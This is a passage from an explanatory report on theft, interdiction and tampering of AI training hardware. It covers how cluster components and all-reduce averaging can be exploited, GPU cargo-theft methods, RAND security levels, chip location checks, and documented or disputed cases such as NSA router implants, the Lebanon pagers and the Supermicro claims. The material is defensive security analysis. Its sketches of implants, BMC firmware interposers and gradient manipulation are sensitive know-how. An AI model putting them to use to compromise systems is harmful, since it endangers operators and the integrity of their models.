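# Theft, Interdiction and Tampering of AI Training Hardware

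## The hardware of a training cluster and the ways it can be attacked

A training cluster is a large group of computers, joined by a fast network, on which a developer trains an AI model. A large cluster can hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. The chips, servers, cables and switches pass through many companies and usually several countries before installation. Along the way, thieves can take the equipment, a spy service can intercept it, and anyone with enough access can alter it. These risks continue after installation, when technicians, administrators and repair firms handle the machines.

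### The parts of a cluster

Most of the arithmetic happens in accelerators, chips built for the parallel calculations of AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how manufacturers package the accelerator with high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips. During training this memory holds the data in use and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

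Each server also has one or more host processors, which are ordinary CPUs that run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. Their memory is usually in separate modules on the circuit board, so the wires between processor and memory are much easier to reach than those inside an accelerator's package.

The same board carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, change how it boots, or install new firmware, the software that runs beneath the operating system and controls the hardware. The BMC works even when the operating system does not. Anyone who takes it over gets the same powers, and as Guo and Tomlinson point out, malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards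 for AI* (2026), a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

A cluster has at least two fast networks. Short links such as Nvidia's NVLink join accelerators within a server or rack, while InfiniBand or Ethernet joins the racks to each other through network cards and switches. Many of these cards support remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the other machine's operating system. Over longer distances, signals travel as light through optical fibre, with a small transceiver at each end to convert them. The cluster also has large, cheap storage for raw data and faster drives close to the accelerators.

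A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit an engineer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file, called the bitstream. Some accelerators are FPGAs, and some network cards and security modules contain them. FPGAs are very different targets from ordinary chips because an attacker can change the circuit itself by loading a new bitstream, without going back to the factory.

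### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle a great many times. In the simplest arrangement each of N accelerators holds a full copy of the weights, written *w*, and the cycle runs like this:

1. Storage servers send each accelerator a different slice of the training data, by way of the network cards and host processors.
2. Accelerator *i* runs its slice through the model, measures the error and computes a gradient, *gᵢ*. This is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and rate at which the error changes when that weight moves.
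3. The accelerators combine their gradients by an operation called all-reduce. Each ends up with the same average, *g* = (*g₁* + … + *g_N*)/N.
4. Each accelerator updates its copy of the weights: *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. Every so often the cluster writes a checkpoint to storage, a saved copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume after a failure.

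Real training runs still use this averaging, but they are more complicated. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers also split the model itself across several. Most also use a more complex update rule than the one in step 4.

Averaging spreads one device's error to every copy of the model. Suppose four accelerators compute 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a single weight. The average is 5. If the fourth reports 28 instead, by mistake or by design, the average is 10, and all four make the same wrong update. The four copies of the model remain identical, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The effect is smaller in larger clusters. Among 10,000 accelerators, the same false addition of 20 would shift the average by only 0.002, so an attacker with one device would need to introduce large errors, or small ones repeated over many training steps.

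In one common form of all-reduce, the accelerators are arranged in a logical ring and split their gradients into pieces. Each piece travels round the ring while every accelerator adds its own share, and the finished sums then go round again until every accelerator has them. Gradients therefore cross many links in every step, and a device on any of those links could read or change them unless the operator encrypts the traffic. Changing a finished sum on its second trip would give some accelerators a different average from the rest. Their copies of the model would then drift apart, which an operator can look for.

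Long training runs save checkpoints so that they can recover from a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Anyone who can read the checkpoint storage can steal the model as trained so far.

### Six words for what can go wrong

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, and it helps to pin them down.

*Theft* is taking equipment from its owner. *Interdiction* is intercepting equipment between maker and buyer, here usually to alter it and send it on. *Tampering* is any unauthorised change to a device's circuits, components, firmware or configuration. An *implant* is a component or piece of firmware that someone secretly adds to a finished device, and a *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. *Counterfeiting* is passing a part off as something it is not, such as a copy as the original or a worn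 chip as new.

A single server can be stolen, tampered with and counterfeited in turn. If a gang steals it from a lorry park on the way to a data centre, this is only theft, because the buyer has lost a machine but has not installed a dangerous one. If the gang passes the server to someone who wires a small extra chip, called an implant, to the board, that is tampering. If a broker then puts the compromised server in a new box with false labels and sells it at a discount as factory-fresh, that is counterfeiting, even though most of the parts inside are genuine.

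If a spy service had diverted the same lorry for a night, fitted the same chip and sent the server on to the original buyer, the attack would be called interdiction. The main practical difference between the two routes is that interdiction leaves the buyer with no missing delivery to report.

The gang could have swapped a whole chip in the server for a malicious one or, if the server contained an FPGA, tried to load its own bitstream. It could not have added a hardware trojan to the existing processors, because their circuits were fixed at the factory.

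### Who can touch a device

No single division of a device's life is standard. Eight stages are enough to show how many people are involved.

| Stage | Who has access | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers; suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | Put a hardware trojan into the plans, or copy them |
| Manufacture | Chip factories; packaging and testing firms | Alter the circuit; divert rejected chips for sale |
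| Assembly | Board and server makers; component and firmware suppliers | Add an implant, fit a counterfeit part, load altered firmware |
| Shipping | Hauliers, warehouses, customs officers, distributors | Steal the device, or intercept and alter it |
| Installation | Data centre technicians and contractors | Swap parts, attach devices, weaken settings |
| Operation | Administrators; customers who rent whole servers; remote intruders | Alter firmware or configuration, often without touching the machine |
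| Repair | Engineers from the maker; repair depots; suppliers of spares | Fit altered parts; read data left on returned ones |
| Disposal | Recyclers, refurbishers, second-hand dealers | Recover data or keys; resell used parts as new |

In the early stages, a single change to a design can end up in every copy of a chip, but the attacker has little control over who receives those copies. During shipping, an attacker can pick the target because the customer's name is on the crate, but has to work quickly and on one consignment at a time.

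Buyers see little of the first three stages and cannot easily switch vendors. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that only a few vendors sell the key AI hardware, and that this weakens buyers' bargaining position. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department map AI supply chains component by component, from manufacture to deployment, including shipping routes and handling procedures, to find the points where someone could tamper with the hardware. The proposal suggests that no such map exists, at least in a form the government can use.

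### What NIST's draft adds

NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. NIST already had security guidance for high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulation, and the draft examines where an AI data centre differs from those systems.

Several of the differences they list are in the hardware. AI data centres pack accelerators far more densely, use more kinds of them, and calculate with shorter, less precise numbers to save time, memory and power. Training also sends bursts of all-reduce traffic between machines, so the networks need extreme bandwidth across tens of thousands of accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at such speeds, and that accelerator networks lack the inspection points those methods rely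 on.

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. They treat this mainly as an engineering problem, to be solved with checkpoints and software that works around faulty parts. But frequent failures matter for security too, because they require a steady flow of spare parts and technicians, which makes the repair stage in the table above part of the daily routine. They also make sabotage harder to notice, since a sabotaged server looks like any other failed one.

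The draft says little about the supply chain itself. Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious actors, including nation-states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They blame the rush for AI hardware, which they say has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They cite a software case, the malicious package that attackers slipped into the supply chain of the PyTorch machine-learning framework in December 2022, but no hardware incident. The passage is therefore good evidence of what worries NIST's staff, but it does little to show how often such attacks happen. They also limit the document to the computing environment and leave the wider supply chain to a separate initiative.

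The draft does not bind private companies. Mondaq's legal analysis, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, says a final version could still be included in federal procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications were.

### What attackers want

An attacker who targets a cluster's hardware usually wants to steal secrets (the weights, the training data, or the methods behind them), to corrupt the model so that it is weaker than it should be or carries a hidden flaw, or to stop or slow the training run. Ordinary criminals are an exception, because cargo thieves steal GPUs to resell them and may not care what they are used for.

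These aims correspond to the traditional goals of computer security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker can pursue more than one aim with a single altered part. For example, a malicious network card might copy gradients, change them or drop them. The defences against each aim differ, though. Encrypting stored weights gives strong protection if a thief steals a drive, but it doesn't stop an accelerator from miscalculating.

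### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. The research organisation RAND (2024) offered a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, with five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from the same organisation, reprint the definitions:

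| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People | Time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
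| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit the third row awkwardly. A disgruntled technician has far less than $1 million but already has physical access to the machine. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The SL5 attacker in the last row has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the attacker in the row above. It also has a state's legal cover and access built up over decades. The billion dollars is a ceiling on its resources, not the price of a break-in. As RAND explained, states develop tools once and use them many times, so one more attack can cost far less than building the capability.

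RAND also words its claim about SL5 more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

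RAND designed the original scale around the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out sabotage, which is also a threat to hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, keeps the same attacker but also aims to protect integrity and availability, and it lists supply chain compromise among the routes of attack. Its main case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. A rival state might want to steal from such a laboratory or, failing that, slow it down. The task force is working towards SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so SL5 is still a target.

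Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible different attacks are for each class of attacker. Software supply chain attacks scored highly for every class. The experts judged a hardware supply chain compromise much harder for the two weakest classes, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence that amateurs lack. These ratings are opinion, and the experts in RAND's earlier study varied a good deal on supply chain and physical attacks. The reasoning still seems sound if "hardware attack" means secretly altering a device before it reaches its buyer. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a computer. Getting such a device into the right machine unnoticed is harder, though a thief who only wants to sell the accelerators doesn't need to do that.

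## Theft of accelerators and servers

Restricted AI servers are an exception to the usual steep discount on stolen goods, because US export controls limit sales of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators to China and buyers there pay far more than Americans do. A DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. Even five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites traders who told the Financial Times that one Nvidia workstation card had more than doubled in price on China's black market since January.

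The price gap is so wide that brokers and smugglers could keep half the Chinese price of a DGX B300 and the thief would still receive roughly what the server costs new in the United States.

China's black market also pays people who smuggle GPUs without stealing them. Fortune (2025) reported that US prosecutors had charged four people with smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China. The indictment alleges that one of them supplied the GPUs through his own electronics company in Alabama. High black-market prices in China therefore don't prove that any particular stolen load went there.

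### How thieves take a load

A company shipping servers often hires a trucking firm, called a carrier, through a freight broker who advertises the job online. The broker may never meet the carrier or the driver, so a thief can use a false identity to get the job and take the servers.

The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how these thefts usually happen. Criminals trick a broker or carrier into installing software that gives them control of its computers. They bid for genuine loads in the carrier's name, then pass the job, with altered papers and a new destination, to a driver who knows little about the fraud. There the cargo moves to a second lorry, whose driver is part of the scheme. The real carrier may learn of the fraud only when brokers ring to ask about missing freight. Sometimes the criminals demand a ransom from the broker for the load's location.

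Other gangs buy a reputable carrier and use its record to gain shippers' trust. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports that this method and the theft of parked trailers became less common in the spring of 2026, while email fraud and misdirected shipments held steady. Verisk is an American data company that serves insurers and collects theft reports through its CargoNet business. In a later analysis, Verisk (2026) warned that a criminal can also change the delivery address after pickup. A shipper who vets the carrier carefully but makes no checks after pickup would miss this.

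Thieves posing as a food transport company took six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million from Oakland by lorry on 29 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, which relies on the local broadcaster ABC7. The shipment was bound for Texas, but investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County, in southern California. Oakland police did not receive a report of the theft until 13 September.

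Washington Post reporter Todd Frankel describes a $31 million theft in *How cargo thieves are stealing millions*. The fake driver agreed to let the shipper track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso. Days later, the trailer turned up near Los Angeles without its 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules.

In the most violent cases, thieves disabled the escort. WIRED reports that one driver rammed an escort car from behind and another spun a second escort car off the road, while the lorries under escort drove on and vanished. Investigators suspect the lorry drivers were involved. In both cases, the carrier's registration number had recently been transferred.

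IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, drawing on NBC News, also describes two attacks on escorts, one accompanying $13 million of server equipment bound for Georgia and the other about $10 million of rack components bound for Texas. The Texas load had a tracking application, but someone had apparently faked its coordinates. Both news organisations relied on the private investigator Gerardo Pachuca, and they may well be describing the same two thefts rather than four.

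The evidence for these attacks is decent but incomplete. WIRED could not confirm the incidents with the five state and local law enforcement agencies it asked. Two people in freight security supported the account, though TechSpot notes that one of them had heard about the ramming from police sources.

### What the figures count

CargoNet recorded 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, but its estimate of the losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. A few multimillion-dollar thefts account for much of the rise. The figures cover all cargo, including food, drink and copper.

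Incidents fell again the next quarter, to 547 according to Verisk. Land Line's *Don’t be a turkey* gives CargoNet's loss estimate for that quarter as $230.1 million, lower than in the spring but still high. Nineteen thefts had a documented value of $1 million or more, compared with nine in the same quarter of 2025. CargoNet also listed the computing hardware that thieves look for, including complete racks, graphics processors, memory chips and optical transceivers.

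These totals are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Rogelberg reports CargoNet's estimate for the first three months of 2026 as $132 million. In June, Verisk gave a lower figure, just over $121 million, for the first five months. Its July analysis then put the first half of the year at more than $359 million, while the two quarterly estimates add up to about $437 million. Late reports and differences in what each release counts could explain the discrepancies. The trend towards fewer, larger thefts looks solid, but an exact total is probably not available.

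Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relays NBC's figure of more than $100 million in data centre equipment stolen since June 2026. This includes cables, drives and routers, but NBC does not specifically mention GPUs. Finance.ua's *У США викрали обладнання для ШІ та дата-центрів на понад $100 млн* reports a higher estimate from Overhaul, a company that sells freight security. Overhaul knows the trade well, but it profits when shippers are worried.

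| Estimated loss | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $725 million | 2025 | All cargo, US and Canada | CargoNet, via FBI |
| $304.6 million | April to June 2026 | All cargo, US and Canada | Verisk |
| $230.1 million | July to September 2026 | All cargo, US and Canada | CargoNet, via Land Line |
| Over $100 million | Since June 2026 | Data centre equipment, including cables | NBC, via Tom's Hardware |
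| Over $150 million | 2026 | AI hardware cargo | Overhaul, via Finance.ua |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

### Where the stolen hardware goes

Many people in the business think much of the stolen hardware goes abroad. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components point overseas. Law enforcement officials told NBC they believe the equipment goes to buyers in countries under US export controls, including China, and that thieves often have a buyer before the theft. In comments to Rogelberg, David Warrick of Overhaul named China, Russia and Iran as destinations.

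IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established where particular stolen shipments went. Scott Cornell of the Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments leave the United States, but his estimate covers cargo of every kind. The empty trailer in Frankel's case was near the port of Long Beach, which is equally consistent with export by sea and delivery to a warehouse in Los Angeles.

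The publicly reported recoveries were in the United States. Police near Chicago found about $1 million of data centre equipment, which IBTimes UK identifies as custom-made power equipment, in one of two stolen trailers. Investigators also recovered $550,000 of network switches that had been on their way to Meta. The export theory could still be correct, because American police are much more likely to find goods that have not yet left the country.

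### What a stolen load does to a training run

Suppose the $13 million load had consisted entirely of DGX B300 servers at $550,000 each. That would be about 24 servers, or roughly 190 GPUs, which is 0.2 percent of a 100,000-GPU cluster. If the owner never replaced them, and training speed depended only on the number of GPUs, a 90-day run would take about four hours longer.

Other assumptions change the number of GPUs but not the conclusion. Overhaul's analysts say a leading AI server rack costs about $3 million. If each rack held 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's largest current racks do, the same money would buy about 300 GPUs. The number could also be lower, because the stolen load may have contained few or no complete servers. Even if the memory modules in Frankel's case were worth nothing, the 40 racks averaged at most $775,000 each, so they cannot have been full $3 million racks.

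At the DGX price, the full $100 million in NBC's estimate would buy only about 1,450 GPUs, or 1.5 percent of that one cluster, and the actual losses were spread across several owners. Stealing accelerators by the lorryload is a very inefficient way to slow a leading AI laboratory, though a university or start-up waiting for 20 servers could lose its entire cluster.

Stealing some cheap parts can idle more expensive equipment. Accelerators combine their gradients in a step called all-reduce, and they can't take part if they can't reach the rest of the cluster, so missing switches can leave working servers idle. The recovered switches that had been on their way to Meta were worth as much as a single DGX B300, but they could have connected many servers. Losing custom-made power equipment could be worse, because a data hall can't run without electricity and there may be no spare. FreightWaves'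 *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* lists difficulty of replacement among the reasons these parts attract thieves.

A thief who steals a server may also get the data on it. A new server on its way from the factory contains none of the buyer's training data or model weights, but a used one going to a repair depot or another site might have both on its drives. A checkpoint on a single unencrypted drive could be worth far more than the machine, so owners encrypt drives and wipe equipment before shipping it.

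A rival state might also want a few units to take apart and study. Stealing an ordinary Nvidia server would gain it little, because it could get one through a smuggler or a front company. Unreleased hardware, or equipment built to one customer's private design, would be more valuable to it, and the loss of even a single unit could matter.

Stolen units can return to the market. A company that buys one from a broker has no reliable record of who held it after the theft or whether they altered it, so the theft creates a security problem for the buyer.

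### Protecting shipments

A registry of serial numbers makes stolen hardware harder to sell openly. After thieves stole a lorryload of EVGA graphics cards in 2021, the company listed their serial numbers and refused to register warranties for them (PC Gamer, *Yes, a literal truck heist over GPUs did just happen*, 2021). In Brazil, a card stolen from São Paulo's main airport turned up on an online marketplace, and the seller's photographs showed its serial number. TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves* adds that buyers spending millions usually want proof of ownership.

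All of this depends on the buyer caring. A Chinese company that buys a restricted server on the black market does not expect a valid warranty and has no reason to report a suspicious serial number.

Escorts deter outsiders from attacking a lorry, but they are much less useful when the driver is one of the thieves, because a single collision can delay the guards while he drives away.

TechRadar reports that some manufacturers install GPS trackers inside trailers. Shippers of high-value loads often also ask to track the driver's phone, but the driver controls the phone. Because a GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, a thief can also feed it false signals or send false coordinates to the company tracking it. Several trackers hidden among the cargo would be harder to defeat than one phone.

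Effort is probably better spent on the handover. Finance.ua cites a report that found deception, forged documents or unauthorised subcontracting in 92 percent of affected high-value shipments. The FBI advises companies to confirm each pickup through a second channel before releasing the goods, and to photograph the driver, licence, vehicle and number plates. Shippers also need to confirm any later change of address, using contact details they already had. These checks cost far less than an armed escort and might have stopped the Oakland theft at the warehouse.

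### Checking a chip's location by its response time

Once a stolen accelerator is installed and connected to the internet, timing its replies to a server at a known place, called a landmark, can also show roughly where it is. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only it holds and sends it back. The landmark then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

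No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes time *T* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip must satisfy

*d* ≤ *cT*/2.

An answer after 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so an all-fibre connection would put the limit nearer 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer, since part of the route could be a radio link. With several landmarks, each limit defines a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

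The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because congestion, an indirect route or slow signing all add time. An honest operator with a poor connection might therefore fail the test. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark, so landmarks need to be fairly close to the places where chips are allowed to be.

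A smuggler cannot beat the test by relaying messages to a chip in another country, because relaying only delays the answer. Extracting the chip's secret key would beat it, because an accomplice near the landmark could then answer on the chip's behalf and the result would show nothing wrong.

Satellite positioning is a poor substitute for the response-time test. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* points out that server racks and data centre buildings block radio signals. The response-time test uses the server's existing network connection, but it can't locate chips while they are being transported by lorry, because they are switched off.

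### The dispute over required location checks

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location before they leave the United States. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was in an unauthorized location. Supporters want a way to detect smuggling after the sale, because a front company's paperwork may look valid.

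A location check is different from a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The two are easy to confuse because a location check is hard to enforce on its own. The owner of a smuggled server can keep it offline and ignore requests for its location. The government could treat a missing response as grounds to investigate the exporter, which requires no control over the chip. A stricter design would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, which would amount to a kill switch.

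China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator asked the company to explain possible tracking and remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. A comment on Schneier's blog quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, who was also "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built one in. The commenter argues that a remote shutdown command would need a radio or wired channel, and that an operator could block either fairly easily. This is a good objection to a simple off switch, but not to a chip that needs regular permission to run, because blocking the channel would stop the chip.

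Nvidia objects to compulsory hardware controls, arguing that hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them. The argument is strong against kill switches, because anyone who took over the permission system could halt lawful training runs at many companies at once, a far greater loss than a few lorryloads of stolen hardware. It is weaker against a response-time check, which only requires the chip to sign a number and need not be able to shut it down. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers may avoid chips that report to the US government.

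The company has since developed its own optional location software, which also uses response times. The software could help an honest owner keep track of a fleet, or find a stolen server if the thief left it running. Someone who bought a server from a smuggler would not install the software.

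## Documented and disputed cases of interception in transit

Unlike a cargo thief, a spy service that alters a server needs the right buyer to receive and install it. The service can interdict a single shipment, or it can alter equipment earlier, at a factory or distributor, and let ordinary sales deliver it. Security specialists call the second method seeding.

### Interdiction and seeding compared

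Attackers must carry out an interdiction quickly because a late delivery may raise suspicion, Microsoft notes in a guide to supply chain attacks. Microsoft judges seeding, or tampering with hardware at the factory, to be much harder. Seeding requires access to the factory floor, so attackers may pose as government officials, or bribe or threaten an employee.

Seeding also makes it hard to reach a chosen victim, and altering more devices to improve the odds raises the risk of exposure. Tony Sager, who used to look for software flaws at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the security journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that attackers had therefore been more successful when they targeted particular machines during distribution.

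If an accomplice alters 100 of a factory's 100,000 identical server boards without knowing where any will go, and the target buys 1,000 of the 100,000, then on average one altered board reaches the target. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The other 99 or so go to other customers, any of whom might find the change.

The odds improve with the target's share of production. If the target buys 10,000 of the boards, about ten altered ones reach it. If the factory builds the board only for that customer, all the altered ones do. Sager noted that the big cloud companies increasingly design their own hardware, which lets them build in security controls and makes a backdoor harder to hide. But a corrupt factory worker can also tell from a custom design exactly where the boards are going.

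A distributor holds finished stock and often knows who ordered it, so seeding there combines some features of both routes.

| | Interdiction of a shipment | Seeding at a factory | Seeding at a distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The crate, for a short time | The production line or its parts | The warehouse or the sales channel |
| Precision | High, since the order names the customer | Low for standard products, high for custom ones | Fairly high if the attacker can see the orders |
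| People involved | A technical team and whoever diverts the goods | Factory insiders and the people who recruit them | An insider, or a front company |
| Main risk of discovery | A late delivery or damaged packaging | Altered devices in strangers' hands; insiders who talk | Stock records that don't match; insiders who talk |

### The NSA's intercepted shipments

The firmest evidence of interdiction comes from the NSA, which practised it. The head of its Access and Target Development unit wrote *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) for an internal newsletter. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014.

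According to the article, the NSA intercepts servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to its targets and redirects them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, install "beacon implants" that later contact the agency's computers. The staff then repackage the devices and send them on to the targets. One photograph shows people opening packages, and another shows a "load station" putting a beacon into a device.

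The article's example is equipment that the NSA knew was bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which planned to use it in its internet backbone. After several months, a beacon in the equipment contacted the NSA, whose staff used it to explore the network. They discovered that a mobile phone network they had never broken into relied on the same backbone. The agency could then collect call records automatically, including the callers' locations, and it went on to reach other mobile networks in the region.

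The article calls these operations some of the unit's most productive but gives no number, whereas Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* relays Greenwald's stronger claim that the NSA did this "routinely". The article doesn't name a manufacturer, but Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the device in the photograph as a Cisco router. This doesn't establish that Cisco knew about the interception. It is unclear whether the beacons were extra chips or altered firmware, though "load station" sounds more like firmware.

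In *Core Secrets*, Maass points out that the author also does not explain how the agency got the packages. Other leaked NSA documents that Maass describes suggest that undercover agents in the field might carry out some of the interceptions and implant work.

*SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, describes implants from a leaked NSA catalogue that fit inside USB cables, network sockets and expansion cards. Some contain a radio, so they can reach computers with no outside network connection. The catalogue is evidence that the agency could install these devices, but it does not show where it did so. Harrison and colleagues conclude that ordinary measures, such as encrypting traffic and authenticating components, would defeat most of them.

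### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers intended for members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The Lebanese government counted 42 dead, including at least 12 civilians, and thousands injured. Lebanese security services told news agencies that someone had probably rigged about 5,000 pagers before delivery, according to the German broadcaster DW.

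Israeli agents designed these pagers, so Israel had no need to intercept them. The Japan Times (2024), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that the agents built a battery pack that concealed plastic explosive and a detonator invisible to X-rays. The plan's weakness was that neither the battery nor the pager had any history on the market, so the agents created fake online shops, pages and posts for Hezbollah's buyers to find when they checked the product.

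They also used a real company's name. Charter 97, summarising the same investigation, says the head of the Taiwanese firm Gold Apollo had allowed a special model to be made under its brand. The model appeared on Gold Apollo's website, but customers could not buy it from the company. A buyer who checked that the brand existed and listed the product would have found nothing wrong.

The pager attack shows that a state can control a supply chain from design to delivery and defeat a wary buyer's checks. It is weaker evidence that a state could do the same with AI accelerators. A front company can plausibly sell an obscure pager, but a new supplier of Nvidia's latest servers would surprise a laboratory. A front company could more easily sell cables, power supplies or cooling parts, because many more firms make them. Unlike a bomb, which has to work only once, a device that steals data also has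 to stay hidden for as long as it operates.

### Trackers hidden in AI servers

US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in shipments of AI servers, though to catch smugglers rather than to spy on training. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Nation (Thailand), cites two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. They said the authorities track selected shipments that they think are likely to reach China illegally. Five people in the server supply chain also knew of the trackers, which were usually in the packaging.

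Two people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips that they said had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some the size of a smartphone, from Dell and Supermicro servers.

All the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how often the authorities did this or when they had begun. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products. The people in the supply chain did not know who had installed the devices or at what point on the route. Someone may have intercepted the shipments, but it is just as possible that a warehouse cooperated.

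If the account is right, somebody opened AI servers before delivery and put trackers inside, which is the hardest physical step in interdiction. A tracker needs only a battery and a radio, though, and nothing in the report suggests that these could read or change the servers' data. Resellers found some of the trackers, but people moving smuggled servers have a strong reason to search, and an ordinary customer might not look.

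### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

The best-known claim of server implants is Bloomberg Businessweek's October 2018 report that tiny spy chips on motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, had compromised almost 30 American companies. If true, this was seeding on a large scale.

Amazon and Apple denied that they were affected, and Supermicro denied the story. Apple also sent its denial to members of Congress, and lying to them is riskier than lying in a press release. Krebs notes that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Amazon and Apple, which does not mean that either agency had examined the boards. Bloomberg published a follow-up with on-the-record evidence that it said supported its account, and made further claims in 2021.

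According to Bloomberg, the alleged chip was little bigger than a grain of rice, resembled a common signal component and held a small amount of code. It was supposed to give access to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), the computer used for remote management, and fetch more code from outside. Harrison and colleagues tried to work out what the chip did, but this description lacked the detail they needed, so they studied other researchers' prototypes instead. The lead author works for Bloomberg L.P., the news organisation's parent company, so hostility to the publisher is unlikely to explain their conclusion about the description.

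A prototype demonstrated by the researcher Trammell Hudson shows that the idea is technically possible. The device sits on the connection between the BMC and the memory chip that stores its firmware, and it changes selected bits as the BMC reads them. The BMC runs altered code while the stored copy remains unchanged, so an inspector who read out the memory chip would find nothing wrong. A BMC that checked the firmware's digital signature before running it would reject the altered code.

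Hudson also pointed out that an attacker could take control far more easily through the board's maintenance connection. This doesn't refute Bloomberg's claims, because a spy service might accept extra work for better concealment. But the claims remain unproven, because a working prototype shows only that such an attack is possible, and independent researchers do not appear to have had an altered Supermicro board to study.

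### Dummy servers and movable serial numbers

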